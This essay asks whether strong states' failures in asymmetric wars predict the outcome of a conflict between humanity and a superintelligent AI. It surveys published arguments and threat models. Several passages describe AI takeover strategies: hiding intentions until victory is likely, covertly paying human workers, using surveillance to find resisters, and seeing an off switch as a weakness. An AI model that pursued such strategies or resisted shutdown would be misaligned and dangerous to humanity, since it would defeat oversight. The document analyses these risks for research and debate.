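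Public opinion at home partly limited British conduct in South Africa. The campaigner Emily Hobhouse publicised conditions in the concentration camps in 1901, and the leader of the Liberal opposition accused the government of using "methods of barbarism." The authorities improved the camps and the death rate fell sharply, but the army went on clearing the countryside until the Boers surrendered. Russia's leaders faced much weaker public opposition over Chechnya.

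Foreign powers can punish a state that shows no restraint. The Ottoman Empire crushed a Bulgarian uprising within two months in 1876, but the massacres caused outrage across Europe. Russia declared war the next year, and the defeated Ottomans had to accept an autonomous Bulgaria. In 1971 Pakistan's army killed very large numbers of civilians in what is now Bangladesh, until India invaded and forced it to surrender. But foreign powers do not always intervene. Plakoudas notes that when Saddam Hussein suppressed Iraq's Shia uprising in 1991, other governments mostly just condemned it. In Vietnam, according to Dell and Querubin, the United States did not use nuclear weapons because doing so would have risked total war with the Soviet Union or China. Their results do not cover destruction on that scale.

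A strong side may also need the people it is fighting. The United States wanted a stable non-communist state in South Vietnam, which it could not have built by killing or expelling most of the population. In 1904, in German South West Africa (now Namibia), General Lothar von Trotha ordered his troops to shoot any Herero man found in the colony and drive out the women and children. Governor Theodor Leutwein objected that the colony needed the Herero as workers. The German government had the order withdrawn after about two months, partly because it was damaging Germany's reputation. The army put survivors in camps and used them as forced labour, and in all, most of the Herero died.

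This last reason does not apply when the strong side wants land without its inhabitants, an aim it can pursue by brute force. Five years after the Murid War ended, Russia completed its conquest of the western Caucasus by driving most of the Circassians into the Ottoman Empire. Many died on the way, and Russia brought in settlers to replace the Circassians.

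## The case that this record counts against predicting an AI victory

Strong states have often failed against opponents with far fewer resources, which may matter to a debate about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect developers to build a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including strategy. They argue that it would almost certainly win a conflict with humanity, although nobody can say how.

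People who predict an AI victory usually draw a comparison with board games. A beginner playing a top chess program can safely predict losing without being able to predict the program's moves. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Go, in which programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Bensinger and his colleagues expect human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's.

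The opposing case is that such a conflict would resemble a war more than a board game, and that even a huge advantage in war has been a poor predictor of the outcome.

### Fixed rules and open-ended wars

Chess results are predictable partly because the rules leave little except skill to separate the players. Both start with the same pieces and can see the whole board, and neither can bring in an ally or change what counts as winning.

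The Elo system for rating players turns the gap between two ratings into an expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

The best chess programs are rated very roughly 800 Elo points above the best humans. At that gap, the stronger player should score 99 percent. In wars between states, the stronger side by Beckley's measure of power won nearly 80 percent of the time. The Elo formula gives 80 percent for a gap of only 240 points, about that between a grandmaster and a strong amateur. A wider gap in chess also makes the result more certain, whereas the United States failed in Vietnam with an advantage of about 50 to 1 by Arreguín-Toft's measure.

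Wars leave open much of what chess fixes.

| Fixed in chess | How it changed in a war |
|---|---|
| The aim | The United States removed Iraq's government in 2003, then had to keep a new one in power |
| The board | Iran lost much of its navy in 2026 but still closed the Strait of Hormuz |
| The cost of losing a piece | France lost only a small part of its army at Dien Bien Phu but could not continue the war |
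| The number of players | The Taliban regrouped in Pakistan after 2001 |

In each case, the weaker side survived or won because the contest shifted to conditions in which the stronger side's main advantage mattered less. If intelligence is that kind of advantage, an AI could outthink every general and still fail.

Millennium Challenge, an American war game held in 2002, shows how much can depend on the rules. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the weaker side, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, then attacked their fleet with missiles and small boats and sank 16 ships. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, and the American side won. But people who fear superintelligence could also cite this game, since a clever commander beat a much stronger fleet.

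Strong states have made large mistakes despite having better analysts. The United States probably had more information about Ukraine and Afghanistan than any other outside power, yet American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days and the Afghan government to last for months. They overrated the attacker in Ukraine and the defender in Afghanistan, so no simple correction would have fixed both mistakes.

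### How far ahead anyone can predict

A smarter analyst might not have done much better. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that beyond some point in the future, uncertainty dominates and more computing power does not help. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) likewise question the common assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unlimited.

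The reason is easiest to see in a system where small errors grow. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every week, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 100 percent. An analyst who starts with an error of 1 percent can forecast almost seven weeks ahead. Making that initial error a thousand times smaller adds only about ten weeks.

Nobody has shown that wars behave this way, and a strategist may not need a long forecast. A thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting the weather, because it reacts to each change in temperature. An AI that noticed changes and responded faster than its opponents could likewise do well in a war it could not predict.

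In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people using simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think huge amounts of computation bring a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting.

The writer Scott Alexander objects that humans are unlikely to have reached the limit of forecasting ability, because they evolved on the African savannah, where nothing pushed them towards the best possible forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability comes from tools and training rather than biology, and that people's tools will include AI. If they are right, an AI in any future conflict would face people with advanced AI of their own. That would help those people only if they could trust their AI not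 to side with the opposing one.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. War is an extremely open-ended task, since nobody can rerun a war to try a different plan, and scholars still disagree about who won some wars. But the tests concern the AI agents of 2026. A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at open-ended work too, so the results are better evidence of how soon one might arrive than of what it could do.

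### Intelligence as one resource among several

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that greater intelligence would be enough for victory, even if AI had it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) accepts that intelligence helps in gaining power, but points out that money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help. An AI might have little of any of these. It might own no property and have no vote, and people might distrust it. Grace knows of no reason to think that an advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh disadvantages in everything else.

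Grace draws some of her evidence from animals and incomes. Elephants are much smarter than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is useful but far from enough to dominate others. Grace answers the possible objection that humans are too alike for comparisons between them to mean much by saying that human abilities can vary widely, and she cites a gap of about 2,000 Elo points between the best and worst chess players.

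Grace's stronger argument is that human power comes largely from knowledge that millions of people accumulated and shared, and from institutions that let strangers cooperate. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the century, working on it. She concludes that we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than any person to match what a whole society can do.

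This argument works best against a single AI only moderately smarter than people. A company that has trained one capable system can run many copies of it, and the copies could divide the work as a society does. Grace allows for this and thinks AI systems slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. She also guesses that AI would be better than humans at absorbing humanity's written knowledge and at coordinating.

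Grace argues that many tasks leave little room to improve on humans, since nobody can play noughts and crosses better than perfectly. In another concession, though, she expects plenty of room in contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. War is often close to such a contest, so she supports the idea that humans could compete with AI in a war less than her examples of elephants and IQ suggest. Overall, she concludes that the danger is a reasonable concern but not overwhelmingly likely to lead to disaster.

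### An AI that still needs people

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that talk of "intelligence" blurs the difference between capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Capability is what a system can do, and power is its ability to change its environment. A brilliant adviser with no budget or authority, for example, has great capability but little power.

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually as people and organisations adopted them. It predicts that people will keep control of advanced AI and argues that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by redesigning itself. For example, becoming better at planning does not give a program a bank account, a factory or permission to run a power grid.

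AI runs on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and it depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print them, and on many other suppliers. People run almost all of this, so an AI that attacked humanity before it could replace them would destroy its own supply lines.

Sullivan's work on war aims strengthens this point, because an AI that needed millions of people to keep working for it would have a coercive aim, the kind that strong sides have most often failed to achieve. It could threaten power-station crews, but it would then depend on them to keep obeying.

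However, people often do obey, as Liberman found in occupied industrial societies. An AI might not even need threats, because it could pay wages through an ordinary company whose workers might never learn whom they were working for. If it later had robots that could run the mines, factories and power stations, it would no longer need anyone's consent and could achieve its aim by force.

The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also protect less in a conflict than in an economy. In an example they give with Bommasani, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. An attacker does not have to wait for a regulator as a drug company does. Some of the outside limits also exist only because people choose to keep them, as Narayanan and Kapoor recognise when they write that such limits "are (and should be)" external.

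They consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea, and they decline to predict what might follow the world they foresee. They do not argue that humanity would defeat a superintelligence. A reader who thinks one is possible can therefore accept most of what they write about the next few decades and still expect humanity to lose a later conflict.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

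RAND researchers studied the most extreme form of AI victory, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team hypothesized that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove this with scenarios involving nuclear weapons, disease and climate change.

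Vermeer's team concluded that some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and cold even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Disease was more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually restore the species. For an attacker to get the number below 5,000, fewer than one person in 1.6 million could survive. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone infected, but isolated communities would still be hard to reach. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places, perhaps near the poles, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases would leave none.

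The team therefore found two routes to extinction that it could not rule out, both extremely difficult. Vermeer thinks an AI would need to have extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed. But Vermeer also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps by accident. The conditions are also likely to occur together. For example, an AI able to take over chemical plants in secret would probably be good at persuading people too.

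Scattered communities resemble guerrillas in that an attacker has to find them before it can kill them. But a people can lose a war without dying out. The Aboriginal Tasmanians lost almost everything in the Black War but have descendants today. An AI could take control of the world's governments, armies and industry while billions of people were still alive, then take as long as it liked to deal with any who resisted. The RAND study is good evidence that rapid extinction would be hard to bring about, but much weaker evidence that humanity would keep control. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's critical review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people warning of extinction, still grants that a superintelligence could probably kill us.

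Vermeer argues from what weapons and diseases can physically do, not from past insurgencies. Grace cites no wars either, and Narayanan and Kapoor draw mainly on the history of technology. Anyone who wants to use Vietnam or Afghanistan as evidence about AI also has to show that superior intelligence can fail in the way that superior material power did.

### Whether the losing powers were the smarter side

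The wars show that material superiority does not guarantee success, which is a weaker claim than saying that superior intelligence does not guarantee it. The United States had more aircraft than North Vietnam, but its people were not innately more intelligent, and many historians would rate Vo Nguyen Giap's strategy above William Westmoreland's. On this reading, the record contains few or no contests against a much smarter opponent. It may even support predicting an AI victory, because several weak sides won by choosing a better strategy.

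The evidence is a problem as well as the definition. Suppose one theory is that a much smarter side always wins, and another is that it wins only half the time. If the two sides in every past war were about equally intelligent, both theories fit the record equally well, and another hundred such wars would not help anyone choose between them.

Someone who thinks the record does count can answer that intelligence in war belongs to organisations as well as individuals. If Grace is right that people owe their abilities mostly to shared knowledge, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right about tools, then the United States in 1965 was much more capable than its opponents in Vietnam, intellectually as well as materially. It had more universities, scientists, computers and professional analysts. David Halberstam called his 1972 book about the officials who took the country into the war *The Best and the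 Brightest*, with some irony. The United States lost even though those officials had every chance to think the problem through.

This answer has some force, but it makes the American failure look less like a limit on intelligence. A 1966 CIA study that McNamara requested concluded that the planned bombing was unlikely to break North Vietnam's will to continue. The United States had a correct analysis and kept bombing for two more years. A government can fail to act on what some of its own people know, and an AI that acted directly on its conclusions might not have that problem.

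The nineteenth century is also some evidence against the view that a large lead in knowledge makes little difference. European empires then had some of their largest leads in science, weapons and organisation, and they won most of their wars. Strong sides began to lose more often as rebels acquired modern rifles, radios and Mao's writings on guerrilla war. Nationalism and foreign aid changed over the same period, so this does not prove that strong sides lost more often because the gap in knowledge narrowed.

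The identification problem is better evidence for caution about predicting an AI victory. American soldiers in Iraq could not have worked out which villagers were insurgents just by being cleverer. Grace raises a similar doubt about AI. People learn partly by copying habits and working alongside one another, and much of what they learn this way may never reach the internet. An AI could learn some of it by watching people through phones and cameras, or by asking them.

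## The case that the findings hold only between human opponents

People who predict an AI victory argue that most of the difficulties that defeated strong states depend on both sides being human. For example, an army needs to tell insurgents from civilians because it wants most of the civilians alive and obedient, but an AI might not want them alive or obedient.

### Victory by invention or by numbers

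Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled a chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "We'd Lose". Part of their case is the comparison with chess. *Book Review*, a long and mostly sympathetic summary of the book, adds that people probably wouldn't know why they had lost even afterwards.

In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that much of an AI's power would come from inventing technology. They estimate that a superintelligence on existing computers could think at least 10,000 times faster than people, giving it as much thinking time in a day as a person has in 27 years. They cite algae as proof that tiny, powerful machines are possible. An alga is a solar-powered factory about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and a population of them can double in less than a day.

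Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. By defeat, he means that "we could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained." *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, assumes that a company trains an AI able to do whatever a person working from a computer can do. Training takes about 10^30 calculations, and running one copy takes about 10^14 a second. The computers that trained the AI could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for one year. Three hundred million is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, until there were billions of copies.

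The record of past wars is more relevant to Karnofsky's argument than to Yudkowsky and Soares's. Karnofsky's AIs are about as able as skilled people and win through greater numbers and resources, the kind of advantage the United States had when it lost in Vietnam. Karnofsky therefore needs another reason to expect AIs to do better than strong states have done. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AIs with abilities well outside the human range, an advantage that no side in the datasets had. Bensinger and colleagues also expect this of strong AIs, partly because adding computer chips is much easier than enlarging the human brain.

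### Bargaining between near-equals

Most conflicts of interest never become wars. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks whether a conflict between AI and humanity would become one. He considers AIs that have goals opposed to ours, can reason strategically and have roughly human power. He applies the bargaining model of war, which also underlies the earlier example of two states dividing $100.

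Suppose the AI has a chance *p* of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and the war destroys a share *d* of what they are fighting over:

AI's expected share from war = p × (1 − d)

humanity's expected share from war = (1 − p) × (1 − d)

If the odds are even and war would destroy 20 percent of what is at stake, each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent, from fighting. Any deal that gives both more than that is better for both. In general, the AI's share under such a deal has to lie between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), where p is the AI's chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys. Goldstein's paper gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is humanity's expected share from war, and using it would leave no range at even odds.

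The width of the range is *d*, the share that war would destroy. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* shows that as long as war destroys something, some deal is better than war for both sides, whatever their odds of winning. But the deal may not be worth much to the weaker side.

| AI's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | Humanity's share under a deal that beats war for both |
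|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 20% | 8–28% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1–0.2% |

Goldstein excludes cases like the last row because the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, and bargaining models "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills." Malo Bourgon, who heads the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, made the same comparison on the Clearer Thinking podcast, saying that an AI as far above us as we are above ants would probably have a decisive advantage. Goldstein's model cannot confirm this, because the user supplies *p*. The model helps to explain whether two sides will fight but does not predict who would win.

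Goldstein thinks war between humanity and an AI with capabilities in the human range is fairly likely, partly because the two sides may disagree about the odds. If war would destroy 20 percent of what is at stake, no deal is possible once the AI's estimate of its own chances is more than 25 percentage points above humanity's estimate of them. For example, an AI that thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning expects to get 48 percent of the original stakes by fighting, so it will demand at least that much. If people put its chance at 30 percent, they expect to get 56 percent by fighting and will concede at most 44 percent.

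Goldstein expects large disagreements of this kind. An AI's test scores don't translate into odds of winning a war, and there has never been such a war. Much of the fighting might be over computer networks, and biological weapons might do nothing to an AI. Some people will also refuse to believe that an AI could be an opponent, and will assume they are certain to win.

The balance of power may also shift too fast for a deal to last. Suppose the AI has a 30 percent chance of winning this year and a 90 percent chance next year, war destroys 20 percent, and whoever wins now keeps what is left in both years. By fighting now, humanity can expect an average of 56 percent a year. If humanity waits, the AI can push humanity's share down to 8 percent next year. Even if the AI gave up everything this year, humanity would average only 54 percent, so humanity does better to attack. The AI would promise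 a larger share next year, but people could not enforce the promise.

Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for a similar reason. Goldstein adds that some bargains would themselves shift power. For instance, an AI that agreed to let people keep an off switch would make itself weaker.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that people can't, which could solve the problem of broken promises. But the article is about bargaining between AIs, and people who can't follow an AI's reasoning would find its commitments harder to check.

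Goldstein thinks a war between humans and AIs would be hard to limit. In the paper's example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. Each therefore holds back only if it expects the other to. Human armies have often settled on obvious limits, such as a river or a ban on poison gas, because both sides had similar things to lose. An AI might have no cities or civilians to protect. Goldstein suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect.

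### Patience without limit

Weak sides have often won because the stronger country's voters, soldiers and politicians had other priorities. An AI has no voters, and if it fights with machines it has no conscripts.

The earlier model of patience and losses, in which a side quits once its losses exceed the value of its aim, illustrates how much this could change. The table starts from the same invented numbers but makes the strong side an AI.

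| Case | AI quits after | Humanity gives up after | AI destroys humanity's capacity to fight after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI loses as much each year as a state would | 10 years | 12.5 years | 20 years | Humanity wins |
| AI loses a thousandth as much | 10,000 years | 12.5 years | 20 years | AI wins after 12.5 years |
| AI's patience has no limit, and humanity never gives up | Never | Never | 20 years | AI wins after 20 years |
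| The same, but the AI cannot find the last resisters | Never | Never | Never | Neither side wins |
| AI depends on human workers, whose strikes double its losses | 5 years | 12.5 years | 20 years | Humanity wins |

Once the AI's losses are close to zero, human courage affects only how long the war lasts, so North Vietnam's method of outlasting its opponent would no longer work. People could still survive by hiding, but they would not regain control of anything.

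But an AI may not have unlimited patience. It might want its machines for something else, or a rival AI might force it to hurry. Mack found that small wars divide the ruling elite even in a dictatorship, and Goldstein's analysis allows for a union or government of different AIs, which could quarrel over a war as a cabinet does. In a story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI called Sable causes human extinction, and all of its copies work together. *Book Review* calls this cooperation the story's most important "hard step."

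The model also leaves out an advantage humanity would have at first. Mack's guerrillas could not invade France, but an AI's data centres stand on land that people control. If people recognised the danger in time and could destroy enough of the hardware, the AI's patience would be irrelevant.

### Human labour and cooperation

On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares said that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own purposes, "we tend to die as a side effect." Taking those resources wouldn't require anyone to surrender or obey, so in Sullivan's terms it is a brute-force aim, the kind that strong sides usually achieve. Of Karnofsky's three forms of defeat, killing and containing people are also brute-force aims, but enslaving them is coercive because slaves have to do the work.

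In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would want people's work. They argue that people are useful for many things but are the best solution to very few. A person who teams up with a chess program now makes it play worse, and when it comes to building a power plant, they write, "humans will just slow you down." If a superintelligence wanted a variety of opinions, it could design AI minds that were more varied than people and cheaper to run.

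This argument assumes that the AI already has something better than human labor for physical work. It might not have that for years, which is the strongest reason to expect some of the lessons of past wars to carry over.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots and self-driving cars. They debate whether and when AI will become "self-sufficient," meaning that its machines could run the mines, factories and power stations it depends on, and build more of them, if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10 percent within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

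Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world spread slowly even after they work. Six years before the debate, he saw delivery robots that seemed ready to appear everywhere, and they still hadn't. Humanoid robots have nothing like the human hand, and a robot that breaks down every week is a poor replacement for a worker who lasts thirty years. Lee expects machines to do 99 percent of many jobs while people do the rest. But the remaining tasks are scattered around the world, so if a mine in Chile needs a person, someone has to be there.

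Much of the necessary knowledge is also unwritten. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra replies that software limits robots more than hardware does, so smarter AI would make existing robots more useful. Companies are short of chips and have good reason to train AI on the jobs that limit production. An AI that learned quickly could work out the rest by trial and error. It might also skip humanoid robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

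How much time that last route would save depends on how long the experiments take. Suppose people spend nine years of a project thinking and one year waiting for experimental results. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in under eight hours but would still have to wait a year for the results. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence would have to run physical tests, but they think the delay would probably not hinder it much. They may be right if better reasoning can replace most tests, but the example of algae doesn't show that it can.

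How many people an AI needs matters, as well as when it stops needing any. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI running. To control that many against their will, an AI would have to govern something like a country, and it would face the difficulties that occupiers have faced. If it needed only a few thousand, it could rely on a small group who had been threatened or had willingly changed sides. Lee thinks an AI that directed unskilled workers through earpieces would still need tens of millions. If Cotra is right that the number could fall much further, the protection humans get from being needed would weaken well before AI became self-sufficient.

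An AI could also wait before fighting. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave mostly well until they have a good chance of winning, and compares this with civil wars, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see an opportunity. Dependence on human workers might therefore postpone a conflict without changing who wins it. The delay would give people time to detect the danger. It would also give them a reason to strike first, as in Goldstein's model, because they would expect to be weaker later.

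### Knowing where people are

Insurgents survive partly because villagers are afraid to inform on them. An AI that could read messages, track phones and watch through cameras would depend much less on informers. It might still make many mistakes, but they would matter only if it cared whom it harmed or if they drove people to join a resistance that could hurt it. An AI that wanted to contain everyone would only have to find people, not work out which side they were on.

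To protect themselves by keeping the AI poorly informed, people would have to organise without devices it could monitor, as Van Riper did in the Millennium Challenge war game. A resistance movement could run on couriers, but a modern economy probably couldn't, and billions of people depend on one for food.

Grace's point about unwritten knowledge suggests that an AI might understand human communities less well than its access to data implies. But people would also struggle to understand the AI. Goldstein stresses that nobody can read an AI's plans from its internal workings and that AIs often behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training. In Iraq and Vietnam, the weaker side usually knew the country better than the foreign army did, but humanity could be both weaker and less well informed than an AI that had studied nearly everything people have published.

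### Restraint

Strong states have held back because of conscience, opposition at home, fear of other powers and the need to keep the population alive. An AI would need to keep people alive only if it still needed workers. Whether it would have anything like a conscience depends on how its makers trained it.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own." Restraint might require much less than full agreement with human values, since an AI that cared even slightly about people could leave them some land. But *Book Review* says even that could be inconvenient, because people might launch nuclear weapons or build a rival superintelligence, and the AI would have to limit its energy use to avoid overheating the Earth. Lawfare's review of their book objects that its case rests on unsettled questions, and how much an AI would care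 about people is surely one of them.

In a war with an AI, people might be the more restrained side. Goldstein points out that data centres may be in cities, so attacking an AI could mean killing many of the people the attack was meant to protect. Losing one building would be much less of a threat to an AI with copies in several countries.

### Sponsors and refuges

The Afghans who survived a largely unrestrained Soviet army had foreign weapons and a refuge in Pakistan. If an AI fought all of humanity, there would be no outside government to send help, and the only possible sponsors would be other AIs. The Soviet Union was unwilling to invade Pakistan, but an AI already at war with every state would have no reason to stop at a border. Remote mountains and islands might hide some people, but those places have few factories.

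A common objection to predictions of an AI takeover is that many companies and governments will have AIs, which will keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AIs prefer to work together against people. The relevant comparison is then between all AIs and all humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the question in their story by giving Sable a large lead over every other AI. *Book Review* calls this another hard step and accepts that events would differ if Sable had similarly capable rivals, though its author expects competition between superintelligences to be bad for people too. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, imagines a war between American and Chinese AI systems in 2030. The systems destroy each other within hours, and the surviving people have to live with seventeenth-century technology.

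Outside help could save humanity only if at least one AI were nearly as capable as the attacker, had its own secure hardware and stayed on humanity's side. People would depend heavily on that AI, and it could withdraw its support as suddenly as Tito did when he closed the Yugoslav border and deprived the Greek communists of their refuge.

### Predicting beyond the human range

The datasets cover large gaps in population, troops and weapons, but the people on both sides needed food and sleep, could die, and thought at about the same speed. A pattern that holds within one range may fail outside it. Water expands only slightly between 20 and 90 degrees Celsius, so someone who had never heated it further would not expect it to become steam with more than a thousand times the volume. Extrapolation can also overstate a change. A child who is 1.5 metres tall at twelve and grows six centimetres a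 year would, on that trend, be over three metres tall at forty.

The roughly even record of strong and weak sides since 1950 and Beckley's figure of nearly 80 percent for the side with more net resources are therefore both poor starting estimates for a war against a superintelligence.

Some explanations may carry over to AI opponents better than the win rates do. Refusing to cooperate cannot defeat a state or a machine that needs no cooperation. Mack's mechanism, by contrast, depends on politics within the stronger side, and nobody knows whether an AI would have any.

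Conflicts between people and other species at least involve large differences in intelligence. People eradicated smallpox and wiped out the passenger pigeon, but they have failed to get rid of rats despite trying for centuries, so intelligence was evidently not the only thing that mattered. Rats breed faster than people and hide better than people, who live mostly in places that satellites can see. But people can study an opponent's weapons and sabotage power stations, which no other animal can do.

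Showing that the human record does not apply removes one argument against an AI victory, but Yudkowsky and Soares still have to show that a superintelligence could turn its ideas into working machines before people stopped it. They admit in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that physical possibility does not prove that engineers will succeed. Their example supports both their confidence and that caution. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written could fit into a speck of material an eighth of a millimetre wide. Computer memory has shrunk enormously since then, as Feynman expected. But a modern two-terabyte memory card still holds only about a fifty-seventh as much as Feynman's speck, even though its storage element is nearly five times as wide as the speck.

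The overall prediction is less certain if an AI needs every step of one plan to work than if it needs only one of several plans to work. If victory requires five independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is about 33 percent. If an AI can instead try five independent methods, each with a 30 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is about 83 percent. In the Sable story the AI often tries several approaches at once, which is one reason the authors are so confident. But the methods might all fail for the same reason, such as a shortage of working robots, in which case 83 percent would be far too high.

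People could check some of these assumptions before any conflict began. Cotra wants someone to map everything AI depends on, from mines to chip factories and power stations. They would also count the people who keep it running and track how quickly that number falls.

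## When the AI starts as the materially weaker side

A newly built AI would own no army, territory or factories, though comparisons between past wars and a war with AI usually treat the AI as the strong side. It would score zero on Arreguín-Toft's measure of material power, so humanity would be the strong side. Strong sides have won only about half of asymmetric wars since 1950, so their defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan might even be a reason to expect the AI to win.

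Whether this record favours a weak AI depends on how weak sides have won.

### Three small forces

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that small forces have occasionally conquered large parts of the world quickly, with only slightly better technology and strategy. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes the view he was answering, that an AI would start in a laboratory with hardly any money and so would need godlike intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

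He offers three early sixteenth-century commanders as counterexamples. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. The table adds figures from Lakeman's *Conquest of the Incas* (2025) and from histories of the Portuguese campaigns.

| | Cortés, 1519–21 | Pizarro, from 1532 | Albuquerque, 1506–15 |
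|---|---|---|---|
| Own force | About 500 men and 13 horses at first | 168 men at first, 62 of them mounted | Usually 1,000 to 1,700 men, with warships |
| Opponent | An empire of about 6 million people | An empire of 8–10 million people | Several states with much larger armies |
| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 warriors by the final siege | Inca factions and subject peoples | About 2,000 men under the privateer Timoji at Goa |
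| Weapons | Steel, horses and cannons, all new to the Aztecs | The same, all new to the Incas | Better ships, but some opponents had more cannons |
| Experience | 15 years in the Spanish Caribbean | About 30 years in the Americas | Decades of Portuguese expeditions around Africa |
| Disease | Smallpox struck during the war | Smallpox struck before the invasion | Played no part |

Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, but had to fight his way out in 1520 with heavy losses. He recovered in Tlaxcala, a city-state hostile to the Aztecs, and returned the next year with a huge allied army. Pizarro seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa at a meeting and gave orders through him for months before killing him. At Malacca in 1511, Albuquerque's 1,500 Portuguese and 800 auxiliaries defeated some 20,000 defenders.

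Kokotajlo thinks technology was important but not enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his weapons and then left, even though they would have known the country much better. He concludes that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, mainly because they had done this kind of thing before. Lakeman likewise says that Pizarro used Cortés's conquest as a playbook. But the local warriors would also have had no immunity to smallpox and no ships bringing more men, so the thought experiment does not isolate the effect of experience.

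### Allies, disease and steel

Most historians now give far more credit to the invaders' allies. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (2021) that the invasion of Mexico would have been impossible without them. The Tlaxcaltecs supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food, refuge and knowledge of the country. Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary.

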